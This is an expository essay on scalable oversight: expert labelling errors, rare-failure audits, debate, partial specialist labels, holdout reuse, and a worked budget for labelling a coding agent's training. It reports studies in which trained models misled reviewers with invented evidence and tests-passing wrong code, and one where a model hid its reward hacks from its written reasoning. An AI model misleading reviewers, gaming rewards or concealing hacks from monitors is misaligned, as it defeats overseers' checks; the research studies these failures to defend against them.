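This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks about a shrinking share of decisions becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as $T$ grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose the cases lie on a line with 1,000 sections, and in each section one of two actions is safe. The agent has asked about 100 sections and must guess in the other 900, so it is wrong about 45% of the time. If a wrong action has an average 1 in 4,000 chance of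 causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one over 100,000 decisions is about 1 in 80,000.

The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, from a class of possible patterns that the agent knows in advance. (The exact conditions are a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with cases that an opponent can't choose too precisely. Both dimensions measure how complicated the patterns in a class can be.) The agent then mostly follows the patterns that have best matched the mentor's answers so far. It asks at random times to keep learning, and also whenever the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a sufficiently similar case. Learning makes mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar cases keeps the remaining mistakes from being very dangerous. As $T$ grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor falls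 to zero. The number of requests grows roughly as

$$T^{(4m+1)/(4m+2)}$$

at most, where $m$ is the number of features that describe a case.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also do useful work in a world where actions have lasting effects and nobody can reset it. Without help, the agent has no reliable way to do well, because one untried action may lead to permanently high rewards and another to permanently low ones, and it can't tell which is which. With a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the limit on requests for help improves to roughly $T^{(2m+1)/(2m+2)}$.

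Both limits are close to asking every time if cases have many features. For a million decisions, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, they come to:

| Features per case | Requests under the 2024 theorem | Requests under the 2025 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

With ten features, the 2025 limit falls to one request per ten decisions only after $10^{22}$ decisions. The agent needs an earlier answer near almost every case it may meet. With $m$ features, halving the distance between answers takes $2^m$ times as many answers, which is 1,024 times as many for ten features.

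These are upper limits for the worst case, and real tasks may have more structure that an agent can use. But the 2025 paper states that its algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The agent has to measure perfectly how similar a new case is to earlier ones. This amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which researchers don't know how to build. The agent also starts with no data. Giving it labelled cases at the start could greatly reduce the number of requests, because it would no longer have to cover the whole range of possible cases by asking.

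## When the human labels are themselves wrong

An agent that learns by asking a mentor for help can become about as safe as the mentor, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will become safer. Expert labels limit training in the same way, because experts can disagree, miss errors, or accept a convincing wrong output. Disagreement is the easiest of these problems to notice, because it shows up when two experts label the same case. If every expert makes the same mistake, their labels agree and look more reliable than they are.

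### Disagreement and shared mistakes

Suppose experts score outputs out of 100, and they all overlook the same flaw, so their scores are $b$ points too high on average. Individual scores also vary around that average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average of $n$ labels then has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With $b$ at 5 points and $\sigma$ at 15, more labels have this effect:

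| Labels | Typical error | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.1 | ±9.8 |
| 100 | 5.2 | ±2.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | ±0.3 |

With 10,000 labels, the random error almost disappears but the shared five-point error remains, so the interval is narrow and almost certainly misses the true average. The interval from nine labels is so wide that it usually contains the true average.

Training a judge on the labels has a similar effect. One expert's random slips don't recur on similar cases, so a judge trained on many labels can be more consistent than any single expert. But the judge also learns any mistake the experts share and repeats it on similar cases. Suppose 2% of 100,000 rollouts cite a source that doesn't exist, and the experts never look up citations. A training set of 500 labels will contain about ten of these rollouts, all marked as good, so the judge learns to pass them and the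 other 1,990 as well. If the same experts audited the judge, they would agree with it on all of these cases, even though it rewards the policy for inventing sources.

### Failures that reviewers rarely see

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a target in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

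Specialists also miss more cases when those cases are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe mixed 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

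This matters most in an audit for rare failures, where nearly everything the experts read is fine. If their miss rate rises from 7% to 30%, each case they pass gives about a quarter less evidence that failures are rare. Both studies used images, so the effect may be smaller or larger for someone who spends 20 minutes reading a rollout.

Planting known failures among the cases can help, especially if reviewers find out immediately when they miss one. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and others tried several ways to reduce misses, and most failed. A short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and people kept up the better performance for a while on rare targets. Rarity had made them more reluctant to report a target, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. A remedy that makes people readier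 to report targets therefore also produces more false alarms, so a second expert should check whatever the first one rejects, which takes little extra work when rejections are rare.

The developer can also use planted failures to measure what share of failures the reviewers catch, though real failures may be harder to spot, as with a judge. If the reviewers catch 40 out of 50 planted failures, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. The developer has to leave out the planted cases when calculating the policy's failure rate.

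### Outputs that convince reviewers

Training a model can make its reviewers less accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to review each answer. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests.

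For the questions, the researchers trained the model against one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. People then reviewed outputs from before and after training on 250 randomly chosen questions per task, without knowing which were which:

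| Task and reward | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the reviewers ended up less accurate than chance. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, depending on the task and reward, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. Over-optimisation normally shows up as a fall in the experts' scores, but an audit by these reviewers would have shown an improvement.

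The reviewers tried at least as hard as before and spent slightly longer on the later programs, but between 71% and 90% of them made more errors. The outputs had changed in ways that defeated their usual checks. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but after training some wrong programs passed every test. The later programs were also more tangled, so reviewers relied more on tests and less on reading the code. In the question task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including statistics.

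When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people much less often, so the flaws in the reward seem to have caused the problem. The results show that training can increase the error rate of the people checking a model's work even when nobody designed the reward to encourage deception. However, the models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and the reviewers worked under tight time limits, so the figures don't predict how often an unhurried expert would accept a current model's mistakes.

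### Reading the policy's reasoning

Reviewers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because it may reveal that the model took a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that made this evidence less useful. The run's penalty for *reward hacking* (earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task) was also applied to the model's written reasoning by mistake.

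According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions associated with it became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, that share stayed about the same.

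If the 26% rise means that 1,000 hacks became 1,260, the number that the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned fell from 888 to about 801. A reviewer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a 10% fall, even though the total rose by 26%.

Clean reasoning is weak evidence that the work is clean, so a reviewer also needs to check what the policy did, such as which files it changed and whether its sources exist. Expert labels can create the same problem as Google's misplaced penalty. If experts reject rollouts because the reasoning mentions a shortcut, and a judge that is given the reasoning is trained on those labels, the policy gets more reward when its reasoning doesn't mention the shortcut. A developer can avoid this by hiding the reasoning from the judge and from the experts who label the judge's training data, and showing it only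 to the auditors. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google follows a similar rule and avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

The reasoning may also persuade a reviewer that a bad action was justified. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian magazine, reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations in another's records. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The reviewer in this test was an AI model, not a human, and OpenAI hasn't said how many records the test covered or why the reviewer did worse with the reasoning. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helped. A cautious reviewer can judge the actions first, write down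 the verdict, and then use the reasoning only to find further problems, so that a good excuse can't overturn a rejection.

### More effort on fewer cases

A developer who checks only a small share of the rollouts has time to check each one carefully. In the question task, three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answers, so people could find them when they had enough time.

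Suppose 40% of a policy's programs are bad and the developer has 1,000 expert hours. Ten-minute reviews would give 6,000 labels. If reviewers accept 48% of the bad programs, as they did after training in the experiment, and never reject a good one, they will report that 21% are bad, with a margin of error of one point. Two-hour reviews would give only 500 labels. If these reviewers accept 10% of the bad programs and also never reject a good one, they will report 36%, with a margin of about four points, which is much closer to the true 40%. Quick labels that the developer already has can still be useful, since slow reviews of a random subset can correct them, as expert labels correct an automated judge.

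People who review the same case share many of their mistakes, as AI judges on a panel do. In the programming task, two reviewers' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63, while the correlation between a reviewer's verdict and whether the program was correct was only 0.49. If reviewers had agreed only because they recognised correct programs, the correlation between their verdicts would have been 0.49 squared, or 0.24. The rest of their agreement must come from something else, such as writing the same kinds of simple test.

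These figures also limit what a panel can achieve. If $c$ is each reviewer's correlation with the truth and $r$ the correlation between two reviewers, the average verdict of $k$ reviewers has a correlation with the truth of

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\left(1+(k-1)r\right)/k}}$$

This comes to 0.56 for three reviewers and cannot exceed 0.62, however many there are. A second reviewer therefore adds more by working differently, for example by reading the code while the first one tests it. Reviewers should also reach their verdicts separately, so that the most confident one doesn't decide for everybody.

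An AI system can help by writing a critique that points out a possible mistake, which the reviewer then checks. If reviewers miss 48% of bad programs and critiques reveal 60% of those, the miss rate falls to 19%. The critic has to find problems that both the reviewer and the judge miss, so a copy of the judge is a poor choice. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such aids hadn't tested them on errors that mislead people, although Saunders and others tested critiques this way in 2022.

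### Debate

*Debate* gives one model a reason to expose another's mistakes. One model proposes an answer and argues for it, and an opponent tries to find a flaw. A human reviewer rules on the disputed point, and training rewards the winner. If one clause in a 400-clause contract is wrong, a reviewer who picks a clause at random has a 1 in 400 chance of reading it, but an opponent that has found it can direct the reviewer to it. If every clause is sound, the reviewer will reject whatever complaint the opponent makes.

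Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that a debate of this general kind can work with very few human judgments. Suppose that solving a problem takes $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory, and some of the steps depend on human judgment. In the simplest version, where a person always gives the same answer to the same question, the costs grow no faster than this:

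| Cost | Growth |
|---|---|
| Work for the two models | $T\log T$ |
| Work to run the check, including reading | $S\log T$ |
| Human judgments | constant |

If the argument grows from 1,000 steps to a million, the models do about 2,000 times as much work, but the number of human judgments stays the same. The honest model can win with this amount of work even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Without this guarantee, an honest model in the original 2018 debate proposal might have needed an impossibly long time to defend a true answer.

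The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The models must write out their reasoning in enough detail that people could check all of it, given enough time. They must also predict how a person would judge each step, because only the disputed points go to a real person. After training, the two models keep debating without human judgments, and the user trusts the first model's answer unless the opponent points out a flaw.

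Another version of the theorem allows people's verdicts to vary at random. If the right side wins a single debate two times out of three, the majority result of 15 independent debates is right 91% of the time. But repeating the debate can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, because the theory defines the right answer by what people would accept at each step. If everyone accepts an invented statistic, a model can use one to win.

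An opponent may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest model can build a long argument whose flaw is very hard to find, and an opponent guessing among 1,000 steps will usually pick a sound one. The paper studies methods that use a single model and no opponent.

Debate reduces the human time for each case, but someone still has to choose the cases. If a reviewer can rule on a disputed point in two minutes, instead of spending 20 on a full reading, 333 hours cover 10,000 rollouts instead of 1,000. In a run of 100,000, the other 90,000 still get no human judgment. The debate results also assume idealised debaters, so they don't show how well real models and tired reviewers would follow the procedure.

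### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some outputs need knowledge from so many fields that no single expert can judge them. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still say that it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a system's accuracy from such partial verdicts. The method needs questions with $K$ possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field:

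1. For each question, the developer picks one of the $K$ specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field.
2. If the specialist says yes, the question has an ordinary label, which gives the correct answer.
3. If the specialist says no, it has a *complementary label*, which rules out one answer.
4. The developer counts how often the system chose an answer that a specialist had ruled out.

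A system that answers wrongly has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The system's answer therefore matches the ruled-out one in only one out of every $K-1$ mistakes. If $\hat q$ is the share of complementary labels that the system avoids, its estimated accuracy is

$$\hat A = (K-1)\hat q-(K-2)$$

Suppose there are four options and 1,000 complementary labels, and the system picks the ruled-out answer 50 times. Then $\hat q$ is 0.95, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%.

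Each complementary label is worth much less than an ordinary one. To match the precision of $n_o$ ordinary labels at a true accuracy of $A$, the developer needs

$$n_c=\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)n_o$$

This is how many complementary labels it takes to replace one ordinary label:

| Possible answers | 50% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 17 | 11 | 9.4 |
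| 16 | 29 | 18.5 | 15.7 |

The developer can combine both kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. With four options and 80% accuracy, asking one specialist about each of 1,000 questions yields around 250 ordinary labels and 750 complementary ones, together worth about 464 ordinary labels. Alternatively, the developer could ask specialists about the same question in turn until its answer is clear. That takes 2.25 consultations on average, so 1,000 consultations would yield about 444 ordinary labels. The method therefore saves little work when every specialist is available for every question, but it is more useful when each question can go to only one of them.

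Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on existing benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test, GPT-5 nano scored 78.0% when graded with all the ordinary labels. Estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 77.0% over three runs, but their standard deviation was about 8 points, compared with 2.4 for 300 ordinary labels. Combining 300 ordinary labels with a larger number of complementary ones reduced the standard deviation to 1.8 points. The estimates were much worse on a set of 496 Japanese financial reports, which the model had to sort into 16 industries. The model was right only about a fifth of the time, and the estimates from complementary labels had a standard deviation of over 16 points.

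Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automated search for better ways to combine calls to a language model. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on all three benchmarks, although for each search method they reported the better of two ways of scoring the candidates.

The researchers generated the labels in these tests from the known answers, without using specialists, so every label was right. Real specialists would sometimes fail to recognise a case in their own field. If they wrongly said no to 10% of the cases in their field, about 3% of the complementary labels in a four-option test would rule out the correct answer. A perfect system would then have an estimated accuracy of 90%, and collecting more such labels wouldn't raise that estimate.

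Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can be put in this form. For example, when a service breaks down, each component's engineers can say whether the fault is in their component. This doesn't help when every component works as intended but the components don't work together properly, because each team would correctly say that its own component isn't at fault.

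## Dividing a label budget: a worked example

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on one million rollouts and can afford 6,000 expert labels, enough for 0.6% of them. At 20 minutes each, the labels take 2,000 hours, about a working year for one person. The company and its run are invented, as an illustration. It might start with this plan:

| Purpose | Labels | What they buy |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the first judge | 2,500 | A fine-tuned judge, if the task is no harder than those in earlier experiments |
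| Relabel twice during training | 1,500 | 750 fresh cases each time |
| Check five times for over-optimisation | 500 | The pass rate to within 10 points each time |
| Measure the judge | 900 | An agreement rate of 80% to within 2.6 points |
| Audit the final model | 600 | If all are clean, a failure rate of at most 0.5% |

The company runs a check after every 200,000 rollouts and retrains the judge after the first and third checks. The first judge is used for the fewest rollouts because it was trained only on the untrained policy's outputs.

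### What each part buys

The 4,000 labels for teaching and relabelling are the weakest part of the plan. Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 labels and added 1,500 per round, and too few labels made their story judge worse than it had been without any training. The company can increase its supply slightly by doing what they did in their rubric experiments, where they kept the labels from each over-optimisation check and reused them when they next revised the judge. Here that adds 100 cases to the first relabelling round and 200 to the second.

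When a check of 100 rollouts finds a pass rate near one half, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Even if the company knew the earlier pass rate exactly, it would notice a ten-point fall only about half the time. If the earlier figure comes from another check of 100, the margin of error on the difference is 14 points, and the chance of noticing the fall drops to about 29%.

Using the same 100 tasks in every check makes comparisons between checkpoints more precise, because some tasks are hard for every version of the policy. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5 between two checkpoints, the margin on the difference shrinks from 14 points to 10. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a formula for adding the judge's scores to such a paired comparison. If the change in the judge's score on each task has a correlation of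 0.5 with the change in the experts' verdict, the margin falls to 8.5 points. The 100 tasks have to stay out of training.

Using all 900 measurement labels on one judge would give its agreement rate to within 2.6 points. But the company uses three judges in turn, and agreement could fall from 88% to 72% across them even if the average were 80%. The last judge can also score the 600 audit cases, so the company can measure it on those and use 450 measurement labels for each of the first two. The margin is then 3.7 points for each of the first two judges and 3.2 for the last.

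A failure rate at the audit's limit of 0.5% would still mean 5,000 failures in a million later uses. If the experts find one failure among the 600, the limit rises to 0.8%.

### Why a label for teaching cannot also measure

The audit labels can answer two questions at once because nobody has adjusted the policy or the judge to fit them. That isn't true of the labels used to train the judge. In Ye and Benton's smallest runs on stories, the judge trained on each expert grading nine times, so it could memorise particular verdicts. A judge might then agree with the experts on 95% of the cases it trained on but 80% of new ones.

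Correcting the judge's scores with those old cases would make the correction too small. One of the method's assumptions is that the model making the predictions is independent of the labelled sample (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026).

*Cross-fitting* is a way round this. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) splits the labelled cases into several groups and, for each group, trains a separate model on all the others. Each model then predicts the cases in the group left out of its training, so every label is used for both training and estimation. The company could pool its 2,500 teaching labels with 900 others from the untrained policy and split them into ten groups. Each judge would learn from 3,060 labels, and the company could measure agreement on all 3,400, with a margin of about 1.3 points.

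Cross-fitting is a good choice at the start of the run if the company has the resources to fine-tune ten judges. But it measures the average quality of those ten, and a judge trained on all 3,400 labels may differ slightly. The labels also describe only the untrained policy's outputs, so the company will still need new labels later. And cross-fitting doesn't protect against overfitting if engineers have read all the cases and designed the judge around them.

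### How a validation set wears out

A *validation set* is a set of labelled cases that engineers use to choose between versions of a judge. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 900 cases, and each version's true rate of agreement with the experts is 80%. If the versions err independently, the best of them will score about 82.5% on average. With only 100 cases, it would score about 87.5%. The points above 80% are due to luck, so the chosen version would still average about 80% on new cases.

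The inflation can be much larger when each new version depends on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with data that contained nothing to learn:

1. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by a coin toss. Half the cases were for training and half formed a *holdout set* for testing.
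2. They kept measurements that seemed to predict the label in the same direction in both halves.
3. They combined the 500 strongest into one classifier and tested it on the holdout set again.

The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The score was too high because the holdout set had already been used to choose the measurements. A fresh sample of 10,000 cases would have put the classifier's accuracy within about one point of 50%.

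The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the general rule. For $k$ versions fixed in advance and $n$ labels, the largest error grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. When each version may depend on earlier results, the guarantee is exponentially worse in $k$, and the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 900 labels and 100 versions, these formulas give errors of about 7 and 33 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

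#### Reusable holdout sets

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, *Thresholdout*, limits what engineers learn from each test. They can study the training cases freely but can use the holdout set only through a program. If a version's score is about the same on both sets, the program returns only the training score. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the program stops returning scores. Thresholdout prevented the false result in the coin-toss experiment.

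The guarantee needs far more labels than the company has. The theorem requires about 2.3 million holdout cases to keep scores for 20 versions accurate to within ten points, if at most one version overfits the training set. The theorem is very cautious, since Dwork and colleagues' experiment worked with 10,000 cases and looser settings than the proof allows, but 900 is far below both numbers.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for machine learning competitions, which reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the same team's previous best. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error to one percentage point with this method takes a million cases, and halving the error takes eight times as many. By that rule, 900 labels keep the error to about ten points.

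#### How bad the wear is in practice

Experiments on ordinary machine learning tasks have found much less damage than the theory allows. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five tasks. In each run they tried 30 random training settings and picked the best in two ways, first using a validation set and then using the same test set that supplied the final score.

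Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but on the three tasks reported in most detail, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model and task. On the two image tasks, choosing on either set gave equally good settings in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because it gave the same setting. The ranking of the models hardly changed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no harm from over-tuning in about 60% of searches. One likely reason, proposed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that similar models make similar mistakes, so trying many of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than making the same number of independent attempts.

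These results are more reassuring about choosing a judge than about measuring how good it is. If luck inflates every candidate's score by about the same amount, the best candidate still ranks first, but its score is too high. Fregonara and colleagues also drew their settings at random, so no choice depended on an earlier score. An engineer who reads the cases where the judge and experts disagree, then rewrites the instructions to fix them, uses much more information from the set than a random search does.

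The company can therefore reuse one set of labels to choose between judges, as long as it calculates the published agreement rate on cases it didn't use to make that choice. Once an engineer has read the individual disagreements in a measurement set, those cases belong with the teaching labels.

### Paying for the choice between judges

The first plan contains no labels for choosing between judges, so engineers would be tempted to use the 900 meant for measurement. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, from June 2026, sets out an accounting that makes this cost visible. It concerns panels of several AI judges and divides the human labels into three blocks:

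$$n_H = n_S + n_M + n_V$$

The $n_S$ selection labels help rank the judges and propose panels. The $n_M$ fitting labels are used to fit a formula that turns a panel's verdicts into one prediction, and the $n_V$ validation labels are used to choose among the finished candidates. The paper's suggested default ratio is 1:2:1. Its experiments measured the winner on a separate test block after the choice was final.

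For candidates that don't depend on the validation labels, the chosen one's expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{C}|/\delta)}{2n_V}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of candidates. With 500 validation labels and $\delta$ at 5%, this is 17 percentage points for 42 candidates and 15 for five. With 100 labels and 42 candidates, it is 39 points. The number of labels matters much more than the number of candidates.

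Actual losses were far smaller. The experiments on LLMBar, which tests whether judges recognise which response follows its instructions, used 100 validation labels and up to 300 fitting labels. With 300 fitting labels, the chosen simple formula had an average squared error of 0.183, compared with the 0.179 that a perfect choice would have given.

The fitting block limits how complicated the formula can be. The most flexible option is a table with a separate estimate for every combination of verdicts. Seven judges who can each answer "A", "B" or "tie" produce 2,187 combinations, so most would have no labels. Simpler formulas had a lower average error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 11 of those. The table did much better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts. Its error fell from 0.224 with 16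 fitting labels to 0.061 with 512.

The exact split of labels between the three blocks hardly mattered. When the researchers changed it while keeping the total fixed, the error on LLMBar stayed between 0.186 and 0.188, and the other three data sets were just as stable. With very small budgets of 16 or 64 labels in total, however, a default formula for the type of task did better than one chosen using the data in seven of eight settings.

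The company should therefore set aside 500 of its 2,500 teaching labels for validation and not worry much about whether 400 or 600 would be better. That is a fifth of the labels, a little less than the paper's quarter, because fine-tuning a language model takes many more labels than fitting a formula with seven inputs. The company can also use the 500 labels to compare the fine-tuned judge with the original, and go back to the original if fine-tuning made the judge worse.

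### Changing the assumptions

The plan depends on the time each label takes, the quality of the judge and the failure rate that the company can accept. Here is how the labels might move if one of these changes at a time:

| Purpose | Revised plan | An hour per label, 2,000 hours in all | Judge weaker than the policy | One failure in 10,000 unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the judge | 2,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
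| Choose between versions | 500 | 700 | 400 | 500 |
| Relabel | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Check for over-optimisation | 500 | 300 | 1,200 | 500 |
| Measure the judge | 900 | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Audit the final model | 600 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Test a safeguard on planted failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 6,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

#### Each label takes an hour

The original 6,000 labels would now take 6,000 hours, about three working years for one person or three months for 12 people. If the company can pay for that, the split can stay the same, but each relabelling round would take 12 people working 40 hours a week about a week and a half. During that time, training must either pause or continue with an outdated judge.

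If the company still has only 2,000 hours, it can collect only 2,000 labels. Dividing every line of the plan by three would leave checks of 33 cases, with a margin of 17 points, and fewer than 700 labels to fine-tune the judge. Dropping a purpose entirely is better. In the table, the company gives up fine-tuning and relabelling and writes a rubric instead, using most of its teaching labels to choose between drafts. It loses little by skipping later rounds of rubrics, which didn't add much in Ye and Benton's story experiment.

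Written critiques are more attractive when each label takes an hour. Ten minutes of explanation then adds only a sixth to the cost of a label, so critiques save money if they cut the number of labels needed by more than 14%. With 20-minute labels, they would have to cut it by more than a third.

This budget has too few labels to fine-tune a judge. If a rubric isn't good enough, the company has to find more expert time or break the work into parts that people can judge faster. With fewer than about 900 labels, it would also have none left for choosing between rubrics, because three checks of 100 labels each, 300 labels to measure the judge and a 300-label audit would use them all.

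#### The judge is weaker than the policy

Some kinds of work are hard even for strong models to judge. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety research proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Their estimated agreement with one another is 77%, while Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed with them on 60%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's figure is about ten points, so it may be only slightly better than chance.

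Suppose the company's judge also agrees with the experts 60% of the time, with half of the outputs good and equal error rates in both directions. Even if its mistakes are random, averaging them out takes 25 times as much data, so training on a million rollouts is about as useful as training on 40,000 correctly judged ones. With 80% agreement, the figure would be 360,000. For measurement, the judge's scores make 900 labels only as informative as about 940, compared with 1,400 for the judge with 80% agreement.

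A weak judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random, and a stronger policy may learn to exploit them quickly. The budget in the table therefore has fewer labels for measurement and the final audit, and more for checks during training. It allows six checks of 200 cases, each with a margin of error of seven points.

If agreement is still near 60% after the first relabelling round, the company should stop. It can't train directly on the experts' verdicts instead, because Ye and Benton's story task took around 150,000 scores that way, 25 times the whole budget. If the company's task needs about as many correct pass-or-fail verdicts, its judge has to reach roughly 70% agreement, even if the judge's mistakes are purely random. The company needs a stronger judge, or tasks where checking the work is easier than doing it, such as code with thorough tests.

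A better training method might also help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes AI agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. On a chat dataset, the best method tuned by people recovered 23% of the performance gap, while the agents' methods recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. But calculating that percentage requires correct labels, so a developer has to buy some before finding out which method works on a new task.

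#### One failure in 10,000 is unacceptable

However the company divides its 6,000 labels, it cannot rule out this failure rate by sampling alone, because that would take 30,000 checks with no failures. Even if it used all 6,000 labels on the final audit and found no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 2,000.

The company can instead add a safeguard that blocks bad actions before they take effect, and measure the two parts separately. In the table, 1,200 labels go to auditing the final model without the safeguard. If all are clean, the model fails at most 0.25% of the time. Experts also prepare 400 planted failures and run them through the safeguard. If it misses no more than nine, its miss rate is at most 4%. Multiplying the two limits gives

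$$0.0025 \times 0.04 = 0.0001$$

or one failure in 10,000. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined result is about 90%.

This uses 1,600 labels instead of 30,000, but it works only if the planted failures are as hard to catch as the real ones. If real failures get past the safeguard twice as often as planted ones, the limit is only one in 5,000. The model also has to be fairly reliable already, since one that fails once in 1,000 has only a 30% chance of a clean audit. If a single failure would do permanent harm, even one in 10,000 is too many for a widely used system, and the company has to remove the agent's ability to take the action that could cause the harm.
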